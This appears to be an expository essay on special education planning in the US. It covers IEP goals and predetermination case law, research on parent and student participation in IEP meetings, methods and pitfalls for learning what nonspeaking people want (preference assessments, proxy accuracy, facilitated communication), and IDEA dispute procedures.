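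The district told Babcock that Endrew had "exceedingly low cognitive skills," along with autism, attention problems and serious behavior problems. It argued that, given these difficulties, small increases in his goals were challenging for him. His parents said that his rapid progress at Firefly showed he could have handled harder goals. Both sides accepted that a plan should suit his circumstances, but they disagreed about what he was capable of.

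A record of slow progress cannot settle such a disagreement, because it is consistent with both views. If Daniel goes from two requests a day to three in a year, his school could call that a good result for a child with his disability, and his mother could reply that he would be making eight if the staff had taught him better. An AI tutor that based his next target on his past scores would in effect adopt the school's view, since it would treat the results of his past teaching as the limit of what he can do.

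Low expectations are also hard to disprove. Pennsylvania's schools did not teach the children they called uneducable, so they could not discover what those children might learn. Similarly, a child who meets an easy goal has not shown whether he could have met a harder one. Ambitious goals can take up months of teaching and leave a child frustrated, but when a child misses one despite good teaching, the adults at least learn something about what he can do.

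Changing the teaching is a more direct test, and Endrew's parents did that when they moved him to Firefly. But few families can pay private school tuition for years in the hope that a court will order the district to repay it. Babcock also ruled for the parents without considering their claims of rapid progress at Firefly.

The judge didn't need an estimate of Endrew's potential, because he could see that the district had kept offering much the same goals after several years of minimal progress, without a formal plan for Endrew's behavior. Other judges could use this approach when a child has a similar history, but parents who object to a child's first low goal have no such history to show.

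## Who is heard when the goals are set?

Justice Rehnquist expected that procedures giving parents a say would produce adequate plans in most cases, an expectation that depends on parents really having a say. Their place on the IEP team gives them a right to take part in decisions, but no veto. If the team can't agree, the school makes its offer and the parents can challenge it.

Many professionals doubted from the start that parents should do any planning. *A 3-Year Study of Middle, Junior High, and High School IEP Meetings* (Martin, Huber Marshall and Sale, 2004) reports that in a 1978 survey by Yoshida and colleagues, most professionals on planning teams wanted parents only to gather and present information.

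### Who talks at the meeting

Sue Goldstein and three colleagues watched 14 IEP meetings in North Carolina for a study published in 1980. None of the children attended. They were in grades two to six, had fairly mild disabilities and spent time in regular classes. Every two minutes, an observer noted who was speaking, to whom and about what. The meetings lasted 36 minutes on average, and the shortest took six.

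The special education teacher spoke about twice as often as the parent. Parents spoke more than anyone except the teacher, which Martin and colleagues take as a sign that they had become actively involved in planning. Other details of the study suggest a smaller role. Three of the 14 parents made 63 percent of the parents' contributions. Typically, the teacher went through a plan that was already written, and the parent listened. Parents and teachers worked out goals together at only one meeting, where the parent was a psychologist who knew what an IEP was for. The schools called off seven other meetings because the parents did not come, and the teacher had already written the plan for all seven.

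The parents were still satisfied, rating the decision about their child's placement an average of 5 out of 5. Goldstein and Turnbull noted in *Strategies to Increase Parent Participation in IEP Conferences* (1982) that the parents in the earlier study had reported being satisfied whatever happened at the meeting. High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that parents influenced anything.

In a much larger study, published in 2006, James Martin and colleagues had observers record who was talking at 109 meetings for middle and high school students in Oklahoma. Of the 17,804 ten-second intervals recorded, special education teachers talked in 51 percent, family members in 15 percent and students in 3 percent. The intervals add up to about 27 minutes a meeting, and the student talked for less than one minute of that. Students seldom did anything the researchers counted as leadership.

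Talking time is a rough measure of influence, because a teacher has test results and legal paperwork to explain, and a student who says little at the meeting may have discussed her plans with the teacher the week before. But the special education teachers in Oklahoma thought students had participated more than the observers' counts suggest. In a commentary for the Transition Coalition, which trains educators to prepare students for adult life, Martin asks whether teachers equate attending with participating. He thinks it is naive to expect students to learn what to do at a meeting just by being there.

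### What students and parents report

For their 2004 study, Martin, Huber Marshall and Sale collected questionnaires from 1,638 people at the end of 393 meetings, held over three years in five school districts. Students attended 70 percent of the meetings. These districts belonged to a project that strongly encouraged students to attend, so attendance elsewhere may have been lower. People answered each question on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("a lot"), with these average results:

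| Role | Felt comfortable saying what they thought | Understood what was said | Helped make the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.17 | 3.52 | 2.90 |
| Parents | 3.75 | 3.88 | 3.27 |
| Special education teachers | 3.86 | 3.97 | 3.53 |
| Regular teachers | 3.74 | 3.81 | 2.60 |
| Administrators | 3.86 | 3.88 | 3.38 |

Students reported understanding the least and feeling the least comfortable speaking. Regular teachers thought they had the smallest part in the decisions, although they have to carry out much of the plan for students in their classes. But none of the averages is very low. Even the students' average for helping to make decisions is close to 3, which stood for "some." These are people's own impressions, and a student who answered two questions could reasonably say he had talked "some."

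When students attended, their parents reported understanding more of the meeting and feeling more comfortable speaking. This may be because adults use plainer language in front of a teenager. But students weren't randomly assigned to attend, so the families whose children came may have differed in other ways.

The schools gave out these questionnaires only at meetings about students with mild to moderate disabilities. Counting minutes of talk would reveal very little about a student who cannot speak, whose wishes adults have to find out by other means.

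States must also report to the federal government how many parents say that schools facilitated their involvement. *Exploring Parent Perceptions of Shared Decision Making and Outcomes of IEP Meetings* (Morris, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) gives an average across states of 76 percent for students from kindergarten through twelfth grade. In Florida it was 80 percent. Florida also asks parents whether the school gives them choices about services, and 78.8 percent agreed in 2018–19. That question comes closer to measuring influence, although a parent who picks between two options the school proposed has less influence than one who can suggest a third.

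To learn what parents meant by such answers, Morris and colleagues analyzed 614 comments from Florida's 2016 online survey about how decisions were made at a child's latest IEP meeting, or about the result. Some parents were pleased, often because the staff had explained every option and taken their suggestions seriously. But most comments were critical. Parents described plans the school had written in advance, and one compared the meeting to a mortgage closing because of all the paperwork. Another complained that parents could attend but had no influence, because "the school supersedes the parent in all decisions." Several had brought an advocate or thought they needed a lawyer. Others did not blame the staff, whose "hands are tied" by a lack of money.

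Morris and colleagues acknowledge that parents with a complaint were probably more likely to write a comment. The comments are good evidence of how parents come to feel powerless, but not of how common the feeling is.

It is probably more common in some families than in others. Morris and colleagues cite earlier studies that found parents of color and poorer parents less satisfied or less involved than middle- and upper-class white parents. The parents in North Carolina were satisfied even when they had little to do with the plan, so surveys like these may miss some differences in influence.

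In *A Structuration Analysis of Individualized Education Program Meetings*, Richman observed four meetings about students with emotional or behavioral disabilities. The parents took an active part but were still largely left out of the decisions. Four meetings are too few to show how often this happens. Richman also describes research in which parents of color faced further obstacles related to their race, ethnicity or culture.

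Parents who do not speak English well may also get less discussion. When an interpreter repeats each remark, the conversation takes about twice as long, so a meeting that still lasts half an hour covers about half as much.

A recent University of Maryland capstone project, *Strengthening the Conditions for Partnership*, reviewed studies and national reports published between 2010 and 2025. Its conclusion is similar to what Goldstein and her colleagues saw four decades earlier. Parents are formally partners, but opaque procedures and the dominance of professionals often limit their influence, and getting services takes an emotional toll on them. Parents and schools worked together better where staff communicated openly and reliably kept their promises.

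### When the school has already decided

Lawyers call it predetermination when a school decides a child's plan or services before the meeting. In *Zachary Deal v. Hamilton Bd. of Ed* (2004), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit considered the case of two parents who had attended every meeting and argued their position at length but had no chance of changing the result.

Zachary Deal was an autistic boy in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In 1997, when he was three, his parents began teaching him at home with a form of applied behavior analysis (ABA), an intensive one-to-one method with highly structured lessons and detailed records of the child's responses. School staff admired his progress. In May 1998 his parents asked the district to pay for 40 hours of this teaching a week over the summer. The district refused, and the plan for that summer provided three 45-minute sessions of speech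 therapy a week.

The district kept refusing over the next two years, though it offered Zachary many other services. His plan for 1998–99 was 95 pages long and included 35 hours of special education a week. His parents mostly kept him in their own program and asked for a hearing in September 1999.

The administrative judge heard 27 days of testimony and found that the district had an unofficial policy of refusing this kind of ABA to every autistic child. Staff had told the parents that "the powers that be" were not implementing such programs. One staff member said she wished people would pay their taxes so that the district could provide ABA for Zachary. She had also flagged his case as "sensitive" in an internal memo. Before or during a 1999 meeting, a supervisor told the parents that they could not ask questions there.

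A federal trial judge reversed the decision. He pointed out that the parents had attended every meeting and advocated forcefully, and that the law does not require a school to accept their view. The Sixth Circuit disagreed with him about what participation means. It found that nothing the Deals said and no data they produced could have changed the district's decision about services. Their participation was therefore only a formality, and the district had denied Zachary an appropriate education. This conclusion did not depend on whether ABA was the better method.

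The district argued that the parents had helped describe Zachary's present levels and set his goals. The court was not persuaded, because the district could not show that anyone had considered the parents' opinions when choosing his services. The district had listened to the Deals on the parts of the plan that cost it little. Parents can therefore help write all of their child's goals and still have no say in how much teaching the child gets to reach them.

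School staff may still form opinions, write reports and propose a placement before a meeting, and they can take cost into account. In an earlier case, the Sixth Circuit had advised them to bring "suggestions and open minds, not a required course of action." But Hamilton County was not allowed to invest in one program for autistic children and then use it for all of them, regardless of how a particular child responded to something else.

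Daniel's teacher could therefore come to his meeting with the goal of eight requests a day already drafted. If his mother brings up the picture of his grandmother, and the team seriously considers a goal about the people he misses, the draft has done no harm, even if the team rejects her idea. But if the school gives every child who uses a speech device the same three half-hours of therapy a week and would never consider more, it has predetermined Daniel's services, however long it lets his mother talk. *Six Things to Never Say or Hear During an IEP Meeting*, an advice article for educators, warns against a milder version, in which staff save time by developing the goals in advance and asking everyone else to sign off on them.

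It is hard to prove that nobody at a meeting was open to persuasion. The Deals had the memo and several indiscreet remarks by staff as evidence, but a district with the same policy and more discreet staff would have left much less. Comparing the school's draft with the final plan can help, although a good draft may need few changes. Counting how often an AI planning tool asked for a family's views would not make it any easier to judge, since Hamilton County met with the Deals many times without being open to persuasion.

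### Helping parents take part

Goldstein and Turnbull tested two simple ways to involve parents more. They randomly assigned 45 parents of children with learning disabilities at five elementary schools to three groups of 15. Before the meeting, one group received questions about their goals for their child, followed by a phone call. For another group, the school counselor attended the meeting as the parent's advocate. The third group got no extra help.

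Parents with a counselor made significantly more relevant contributions than parents without extra help, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistic. The counselors introduced the parents, asked the first few questions, directed other questions to the parents, encouraged their answers and summed up at the end. Sending parents questions in advance made no significant difference to how much they contributed, although a study this small could easily have missed a modest effect. More fathers came to the meetings in the group that received questions, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards and had not set out to test it.

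Parents in the three groups did not differ in how satisfied they were, or even in how much they thought they had participated. The counselors also worked for the schools, so while they could help a nervous parent speak, they might have found it harder to support a parent who wanted something expensive.

Some states now offer a facilitator who has no stake in the plan and, unlike most mediators, may come before there is a formal dispute. Morris and colleagues describe how facilitators help the team agree on ground rules, communicate and work together. They also suggest giving each person equal time to present and discuss information, and checking that everyone agrees before moving on. These ideas are reasonable, but the counselor experiment does not test them, because facilitators, unlike advocates, don't take the parent's side.

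The special education teacher facilitates most meetings. Beck and DeSutter studied special educators in this role, found that the problems they faced and the techniques they used varied, and concluded that these teachers needed training. Training could make a teacher better at running a discussion, but it would not make her neutral about a plan she drafted and will have to carry out.

### Teaching students to lead

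Inviting students to the meeting without preparing them may do little good. Martin, Huber Marshall and Sale cite several studies of students who attended without instruction. The students did not know what to do or what the meeting was for, and felt that nobody listened when they spoke. Some of the researchers worried that the experience could put students off school.

The Self-Directed IEP is a set of lessons that teaches students to run their own meetings. *Increasing Student Participation in IEP Meetings* reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 130 secondary students to the lessons or a control group, then observed 130 meetings with 764 participants. They used the same kind of ten-second sampling as the Oklahoma study. The lessons strongly affected how much students talked and whether they started and led the meetings, and participants' answers to a later survey matched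 the observers' records.

Students with more extensive disabilities can also learn these skills. Allen and colleagues (2001) taught a modified version of the lessons to students with moderate intellectual disabilities, and their participation skills improved significantly. In another small study, five students with various disabilities later used the skills they had learned in their real IEP meetings. The students observed in Oklahoma were therefore silent partly because nobody had taught them how to take part or given them much chance to, not simply because of their disabilities.

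The Self-Determined Learning Model of Instruction involves students beyond the IEP meeting. A student chooses a goal, plans how to reach it, and later checks the results and adjusts the plan or the goal. Palmer and colleagues (2012) combined the model with lessons on planning for adult life to increase students' participation in planning and their self-determination scores, which reflect how well they make choices and act on them. A student's score could rise even if adults still chose most of the goals in the IEP.

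### Did more talk change the plans?

Goldstein and Turnbull counted parents' contributions. The Self-Directed IEP trial measured how much students talked and led, how much of the meeting dealt with life after school, and how teachers rated students' skills and opportunities. The experiments are good evidence that preparation and encouragement change the meeting, but none of these measures shows whether a student ended up with different goals or services, or did better the following year.

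Researchers could answer this question by asking students before the meeting what they want and having outside raters compare those answers with the finished plans. If the lessons give students real influence, the plans should match students' wishes more closely for those who took the lessons than for those who did not. The raters would also need to look at the services, since the Deals' influence did not extend to them.

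In his commentary, Martin points out that students with better self-determination skills also tend to do better academically. This association does not show that speaking up at an IEP meeting improves a student's results, because students who do well at school may find it easier to develop self-determination skills, or may have teachers who give them more choices.

A trained student could also open the meeting, introduce everyone and read out goals that her teacher had prepared. Observers would record her as leading the meeting, although she had chosen none of the goals.

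## How can others find out what a person wants who cannot say it?

Lessons in running a meeting help students who can say what they want when given the chance, but they would do little for Daniel, who cannot speak. The adults around him can ask questions that he can answer with a nod or a tap, watch what he chooses, or ask his mother. Researchers have tested all of these methods, often with people who have intellectual disabilities or dementia, and have found that they can lead to errors even when the people using them mean well.

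### Asking, and the pull toward yes

Someone who has few words can answer a yes-or-no question with a nod, but the answer may not show what the person wants. In *When in Doubt Say Yes* (1981), Carol Sigelman and colleagues asked people with intellectual disabilities a question and also its opposite, such as whether they were usually happy and whether they were usually sad. Many said yes to both. This tendency to say yes whatever the question, known as acquiescence, was stronger in people with lower IQ scores. Sigelman and colleagues concluded that yes-or-no questions were likely to produce invalid answers for most purposes.

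An interviewer who also asks the opposite question learns which answers to distrust, but not what the person feels. A reliable person can also look unreliable this way, since a man who is cheerful at work and miserable every evening may truthfully say that he is both happy and sad. Sigelman's group also tried either-or questions, such as "Are you usually happy or usually sad?", which nobody can answer just by agreeing. But some people tend to pick whichever option they heard last, so the interviewer should ask again with the order reversed.

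Later researchers have adapted whole questionnaires. *Effect of Indoor Climbing on Occupational Self-Efficacy and Employability*, a trial with adults with intellectual disabilities, used plain wording without negatives or technical terms. Participants could answer "yes," "somewhat" or "no," and the interviewer showed them these options on printed cards at the start. A finer scale would record more detail, but it would require more abstract thinking and could lead to missing answers.

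Mark Rapley and Charles Antaki objected to the idea that people with intellectual disabilities are prone to say yes. *Questioning the answer* explains that they studied interviews closely and argued that psychologists were blaming the person for something the interview produced. For instance, an interviewer who repeats a question implies that the first answer was wrong, so a cooperative person changes it. If Rapley and Antaki are right, a school should improve its interviewing before it discounts a student's answers. The link with IQ suggests that difficulty understanding the question also matters, so a careful interviewer would allow for both.

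Open-ended questions such as "Tell me about lunch" suggest less of the answer, but they are hard for someone who is rarely asked them. According to *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability*, adults with intellectual disabilities usually have fewer chances than other people to talk about their past, and may feel they have to give the answers an authority figure expects. The study tested whether it helps to practice answering open-ended questions before the interview turns to the events that matter. Earlier research had repeatedly found that such practice helps children give more information.

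Some people answer in ways that an interviewer could easily dismiss. In the *Autism Voices* interviews with autistic young people, those who spoke very little were more likely to stay silent, echo the question or use a stock phrase. The researchers concluded that these responses were also communication. Outright refusals were rare, and often came when the interviewer asked what made the person sad or worried. Some participants answered such questions by naming things they liked, so an interviewer could hear about many things they enjoyed without learning much about what was wrong.

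Other people understand the question but agree to things they don't want. In *Experiences of people with memory disorders and their spouse carers*, a man with a memory disorder took the same memory test at every appointment. It made him feel bad, but he never told the nurse he would rather not take it. Professionals may also ask someone else instead of the person. The study's title quotes a complaint about this: "They ask my wife questions that they should ask me."

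### Watching what a person chooses

Behavior analysts try to find out what a person wants without relying on language. They offer the person things and record which ones the person takes. They call this a preference assessment, and they mostly use it to find rewards for teaching.

Wayne Fisher and colleagues (1992) offered people with severe and profound disabilities two items at a time, pairing each item once with every other, and ranked the items by how often each person picked them. This is more informative than offering one item at a time, because some people reach for everything they are offered. But it is slow, since six items make 15 pairs and 16 items make 120.

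DeLeon and Iwata (1996), in *Evaluation of a multiple-stimulus presentation format for assessing reinforcer preferences*, tried a faster method with seven people. They set out all the items at once and removed each one after the person chose it. This produced rankings similar to those from the paired method in less than half the time. They also tried putting the chosen item back each time, which lets a person take the same thing over and over. Some items that people never chose under that rule still worked as rewards, so ignoring an item does not necessarily mean disliking it.

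Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Multiple Stimulus Without Replacement (MSWO) Preference Assessment Session Description* explains how to offer a set of items that shrinks after each choice. Suppose Daniel's speech therapist follows its steps with a cracker, bubbles, a toy train, a drum, a picture book and putty. She lets him try each for a few seconds, then lines them up two inches apart and says, "Pick one." He gets about 30 seconds with his choice, or long enough to finish the bite, while she keeps the others out of reach. She then leaves out the item he chose and moves the item at the left end of the line to the right end. EBIP's *Multiple Stimulus without Replacement (MSWO) Preference Assessment*, an online guide, explains that this move helps detect a child who only picks from one side. The therapist continues until no items are left or Daniel takes nothing for 30 seconds, and she runs at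 least three sessions to see whether the order of his choices is stable.

An item's score is the number of times Daniel picked it divided by the number of times it was on the table. If he takes the cracker first in all three sessions, it scores 3 out of 3, or 100 percent. If he always takes the bubbles second, they score 3 out of 6, or 50 percent. If he always takes the putty last, it scores 3 out of 18, or 17 percent, even though he never turned it down. Each score depends on what else is on the table, so adding a better toy would lower most of them.

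A high score is also only a prediction that the item will work as a reward. *The effect of magnitude on the displacement of leisure items* points out that nobody can call an item a reward until giving it makes the person do something more often. The therapist could test the bubbles by giving them to Daniel each time he completes a task and checking whether he completes it more often.

Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026), in *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, did this with kinds of attention instead of toys. Two autistic teenagers at a residential school chose between photographs of an adult giving attention, such as a high-five, and then got what the chosen photograph showed for a few seconds. One of them, Marley, picked head rubs 92 percent of the time they were offered and eye contact 22 percent. Neither boy ever picked a blank card that brought no attention. Both learned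 new tasks more efficiently when they earned their favorite kind of attention than their least favorite, though even the least favorite worked as a reward when nothing better was available.

The researchers put head rubs on Marley's list because his caregivers had suggested them, and the caregivers were right. But the researchers included eye contact because it was one of the two things his caregivers gave him most often. When an adult was ignoring the other boy, Alex, he asked for comments about his schedule more than for almost anything else, yet he later picked them least often from the cards. Perhaps he wanted to know what was going to happen next but did not particularly enjoy hearing about it, a difference that a ranking by choice would miss.

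Caregivers are less reliable when they have to rank a person's preferences themselves. Green and colleagues (1988) recorded which items seven people with profound disabilities approached, and found that the results did not match staff opinions. In a second experiment with five of these people, the items they had consistently approached usually worked as rewards in teaching. The items staff had picked did not, unless the person had also approached them in the assessment. The study was small, but its method is hard to fault on this point because the test did not depend on anyone's opinion. It is sensible to let people who know Daniel suggest which items to offer him and let Daniel rank them.

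*Exploring Teachers' Familiarity and Perceptions of Preference Assessments* (Gutierrez Miranda, Meadan and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is little research on how often special education teachers use preference assessments. These assessments do not always work for people with the most extensive physical and intellectual disabilities, who may be unable to reach for an item or look along a row of items.

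A person's choices can also depend on how the test is run. *The effect of magnitude on the displacement of leisure items* cites an experiment in which people ranked some leisure items higher when they could keep them for 15 minutes instead of 15 seconds. This makes sense for an item like a puzzle, which takes longer than 15 seconds to enjoy.

Politeness can also distort choices. Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026), in *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, worked with four people aged 80 to 96, all of whom could speak in full sentences. Dorothy, who was 96, asked whether the researchers were selling the items. She ranked a drawing pad in the middle, but the researchers found it unused when they returned. After they told her that nobody would be offended if she disliked something, she stopped choosing drawing, except once when it was the last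 item left. Overall, though, neither her rankings nor those of Luka, whose care staff suspected that he picked things to please people, changed much.

Anna, also 96, and Nina, 91, most wanted conversation, which was not among the items offered. Nina told the researchers, "No one here talks to me." Anna hardly touched the items because she preferred talking to the researcher. After the researchers began each session with ten minutes of conversation, she spent an average of 58 percent of the session with a book she had previously ignored.

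These assessments rank only the snacks, toys and activities that someone thought to offer. A therapist could learn from one that Daniel likes bubbles better than a drum, but not whether he wants to live near his grandmother or whether he wants to change schools, because he cannot sample either for ten seconds. An AI system that learned his preferences from such sessions would have no data on either question.

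### Asking someone who knows the person

For larger decisions, schools, doctors and courts usually turn to a proxy, most often a relative. Most of the evidence on whether proxies know what the person wants comes from medicine. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that at least 70 percent of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and that only about 5 percent of patients can make that decision themselves.

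Researchers cannot ask a patient in a coma whether the proxy chose correctly, so they use imaginary cases. For example, they ask a patient who can still answer whether doctors should try to restart her heart if she had been in a coma for months after a stroke. Separately, they ask her husband what she would say. David Shalowitz and two colleagues combined 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies and 19,526 pairs of answers. The proxies predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 percent of the time. Proxies the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help.

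A crude rule can predict patients' treatment choices much better than random guessing between yes and no, which would be right half the time. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule based on what most Americans say they want. It assumed that patients would accept life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the rule with proxies, the rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and the proxies in 78.4 percent, so knowing the patient personally gave the proxies no advantage over a rule that was the same for everyone. Many of these scenarios were fairly easy, which is probably why the proxies did better than in the full set of studies.

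A high rate of agreement can hide this problem. A study of stroke decisions with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patients and their proxies about a clot-dissolving drug. They agreed 96 percent of the time, but almost everyone said yes. Because 97.5 percent of patients and 97.5 percent of proxies wanted the drug, they would have agreed by chance in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1 percent of cases. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the proxies actually achieved:

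κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Five patients would have refused the drug, and the proxies identified only one of them. In the hardest scenario, joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02. Proxies can score well overall by being right only about people with common wishes, but they are most needed for people whose wishes are unusual.

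More recent research on dementia has produced similar figures. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found that proxies' accuracy ranged from 33 to 100 percent across studies, with a median of 71 percent. In one of those studies, Chau and colleagues (2010) asked whether the person would want to move into residential care, a question closer to everyday life than resuscitation. Proxies were right 79.5 percent of the time about people without cognitive impairment, but only 62.5 percent about people with it. Part of that gap could come from impaired people giving less consistent answers themselves.

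The evidence is mixed on whether family conversations help proxies predict what a patient wants. Two studies by Sulmasy and colleagues in the same review found that proxies were more accurate when they had discussed the patient's preferences, while two by Moorman and colleagues found no such benefit. According to *I Wish I Knew*, talking seems only to make proxies less likely to answer that they do not know. If so, conversation can make proxies more confident without making them more accurate. Specific information may work better than general talk. In a trial by Volandes and colleagues (2009) with only 14 patient-proxy pairs, all the proxies who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description.

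Proxies tend to err in certain directions, including toward their own preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they themselves did.

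Proxies also tend to underrate how much things matter to the person and how good the person's life is. Whitlatch and colleagues (2009), whom Clayton and colleagues cite, found that family members usually knew which values were important to a relative with cognitive impairment, but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values. White-Koning and colleagues (2007) surveyed 500 European children aged 8 to 12 who had cerebral palsy and could answer for themselves. The children rated most aspects of their quality of life higher than their parents did. Parents under more stress gave lower ratings. The main exception was that parents were more likely to rate a child's life too highly when the child reported severe pain.

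The same gap appears in expectations for the future. *Perceptions and Expectations of Youth With Disabilities* (Wagner and colleagues, 2007) describes a national survey of students in special education, who generally had higher expectations for their adult lives than their parents had for them. The parents' expectations may have been more accurate, but an IEP team that asks only the parents is likely to hear lower expectations than the student has.

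Asking parents to predict their child's answer can help. Sheldrick and colleagues (2012) asked parents of autistic teenagers to rate the teenager's quality of life and to predict how the teenager would rate it. The predictions were closer to the teenagers' own ratings than the parents' ratings were. Some of the apparent error in the parents' ratings is therefore real disagreement, which parents can set aside when asked. Daniel's team could ask his mother both what she wants for him and what she thinks he would say.

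All of these studies are limited to people who can answer for themselves, because researchers need the person's own answer to score a proxy. Nobody can calculate how accurate a mother is when she speaks for a child who has never been able to answer a question. She may be right less than 68 percent of the time, because she has never had his answers to learn from, or more often, because she has spent years learning to read him.

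### Who is typing?

In the 1990s, many families came to believe that facilitated communication let them learn what a nonspeaking relative wanted without guessing. Rosemary Crossley had developed the method in Australia, and Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University popularized it in the United States. A helper, called a facilitator, supports the nonspeaking person's hand or arm while the person types. Autistic people whom professionals had thought incapable of language began to produce fluent sentences. Daniel's use of his tablet is different because nobody touches him or the tablet when he taps a picture.

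In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), Wheeler and colleagues tested the method at a New York institution where staff were using it. They chose nine facilitators and the 12 residents whom staff considered best at it. Each resident looked at a picture of a familiar object and typed its name with a facilitator's support. The facilitator saw either no picture, the same picture or a different one, and neither person could see what the other was looking at.

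The residents typed correct names only when the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the two saw different pictures, the typed word was sometimes the name of the facilitator's picture. Anxiety, tiredness or trouble finding the word might explain why a resident typed nothing or made a mistake, but he could not have typed the name of a picture he had never seen.

Other teams ran similar tests. Schlosser and colleagues reviewed these tests in *Facilitated Communication and Authorship* (2014) and concluded that the messages came from the facilitators. Hemsley and colleagues (2018) searched for later studies and found no new evidence that the messages came from the disabled person. That year the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, the professional body for speech therapists, told its members not to use the method.

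Defenders argue that the tests are unfair because a nonspeaking person may freeze when strangers try to prove he is a fraud, and because naming pictures on demand is a poor measure of conversation. They also point to people who began with a facilitator and later typed without anyone touching them. Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996) gave 43 students repeated practice over several weeks and reported that some could type words the facilitator had not seen. Mark Mostert's 2001 review found that studies with better controls did not support the method. If practice made the method work, defenders could have shown it many times by now with a simple test.

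The dispute is now about letterboards, which a helper holds up while the person points to letters without physical support. In *Eye-Tracking Reveals Agency in Assisted Autistic Communication*, Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) fitted nine nonspeaking autistic people with eye trackers. The participants pointed to about one letter a second, rarely made spelling mistakes, and usually looked at a letter about half a second before pointing to it. Their timing also resembled that of fluent typists. The researchers argued that people waiting for cues from a helper would not behave this way.

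Katharine Beals replied in *A Recent Eye-Tracking Study Fails to Reveal Agency in Assisted Autistic Communication* (2021) that the helper was holding the board and could have moved it, perhaps without realizing, and that looking at a letter before pointing to it does not show who chose it. She added that the experiment left out the obvious check of asking about something the helper did not know. This last objection is the most important. The eye-tracking data make crude letter-by-letter cueing less plausible, but the researchers could have tested authorship directly and did not.

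A nonspeaking person who fails a test of authorship may still have something to say and be able to spell. In *Literacy in Nonspeaking Autistic People* (2024), Jaswal and colleagues had 31 autistic people with little or no speech tap letters as they lit up on a tablet. They reported that many were faster when the letters spelled a sentence they had just heard than when the letters made no sense. This is some evidence that they knew how words are spelled, and a good reason to teach them to type independently, but it does not show who composes the messages when someone else holds the letter board.

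Almost no one in this dispute accuses the helpers of lying. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) asked volunteers to rest their fingers on a partner's and help them answer simple yes-or-no questions. The partner was working with the experimenters and never heard the questions. The volunteers still produced mostly correct answers and gave their partner part of the credit. People can therefore choose an answer, move toward it and sincerely feel that it came from someone else.

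In 1992 Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, was supporting a nonspeaking teenager's hand when the girl appeared to type that members of her family had sexually abused her. Howard Shane, a communication specialist from Boston, tested the pair by showing them different pictures. The typed answers matched the pictures Boynton had seen. She gave up the method and later became one of its critics. Until the test, she had believed the words were the girl's, so anyone relying on her honesty would have reached the wrong conclusion.

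A school can easily do the same check. If an aide starts steadying Daniel's hand, or his tablet starts finishing his sentences, his teacher can show him something in the hallway that neither the aide nor the tablet has any information about, then ask him what he saw.

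## What happens when family and school disagree?

Suppose by January Daniel is making eight unprompted requests a day. Because he has reached his goal, the district proposes to cut his speech therapy from three half-hour sessions a week to one. His mother thinks he reached it because of the therapy, and he still has no good way to refuse things or to talk about his grandmother. She and the district agree on the number of requests but not on what he needs next. IDEA gives her several ways to contest the change, which differ in cost, speed and who decides.

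### From the first letter to the courtroom

The district must write to her a reasonable time before it makes the change. Under federal rules, it must explain what it proposes and why, which tests and records it relied on, and which other options it rejected. It must give her the same explanation if it refuses something she has asked for. Putting its reasons in writing makes it awkward for the district to give different ones later. The company that makes Daniel's tablet has no such duty under IDEA, and could rearrange his vocabulary in an overnight software update.

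A parent who disagrees with the district's speech evaluation can ask for an independent one at public expense. The district must then either pay for it or request a hearing to show that its own evaluation was sound. The IEP team has to consider the independent evaluator's findings but does not have to agree with them.

She may also discover that the therapist missed eleven sessions in the fall. A state complaint would suit that problem well, because an investigator can count missed sessions in the therapist's log. A complaint can also raise the question of whether one session a week is enough for Daniel, but that is harder to tell from paperwork. Any person or organization can file one for free, without a lawyer, within a year of the violation. In one case, the Oregon Department of Education forwarded the complaint to the district, and an investigator sent the district a list of the allegations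 and a deadline for answering them. The department had 60 days to issue an order, unless there were exceptional circumstances or both sides agreed to more time for mediation or a local settlement.

In mediation, a neutral person paid by the state helps the family and school negotiate but cannot impose a result. Both sides must agree to take part. The discussions are confidential, and a court can enforce a signed agreement. Daniel's mother and the district might settle on two sessions a week and a review in May.

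A parent who wants a binding decision can file a due process complaint, normally within two years of learning about the problem. The district must hold a resolution meeting within 15 days, and it may not bring a lawyer unless the parent does. The two sides can agree to skip this meeting or use mediation instead. If they have not settled after 30 days, the case can go to a hearing, where each side presents documents and questions the other's witnesses. The hearing officer then has 45 days to decide but can extend the deadline at either side's request. The losing side can go to state or federal court, in some states only after an appeal to a state reviewer.

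Hearings often take much longer than 45 days. *Rethinking Special Education Dispute Resolution at IDEA's 50th Anniversary* (2025), a report by AASA, the national association of school superintendents, reports that more than 80 percent of due process cases ran past that limit in 2023. It also cites a study by Gomez and colleagues (2022) in which cases about students with emotional disturbance took about nine and a half months on average. At that pace, Daniel would be in the next grade before anyone decided how much therapy he should have had this year.

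### Rules that shift the advantage

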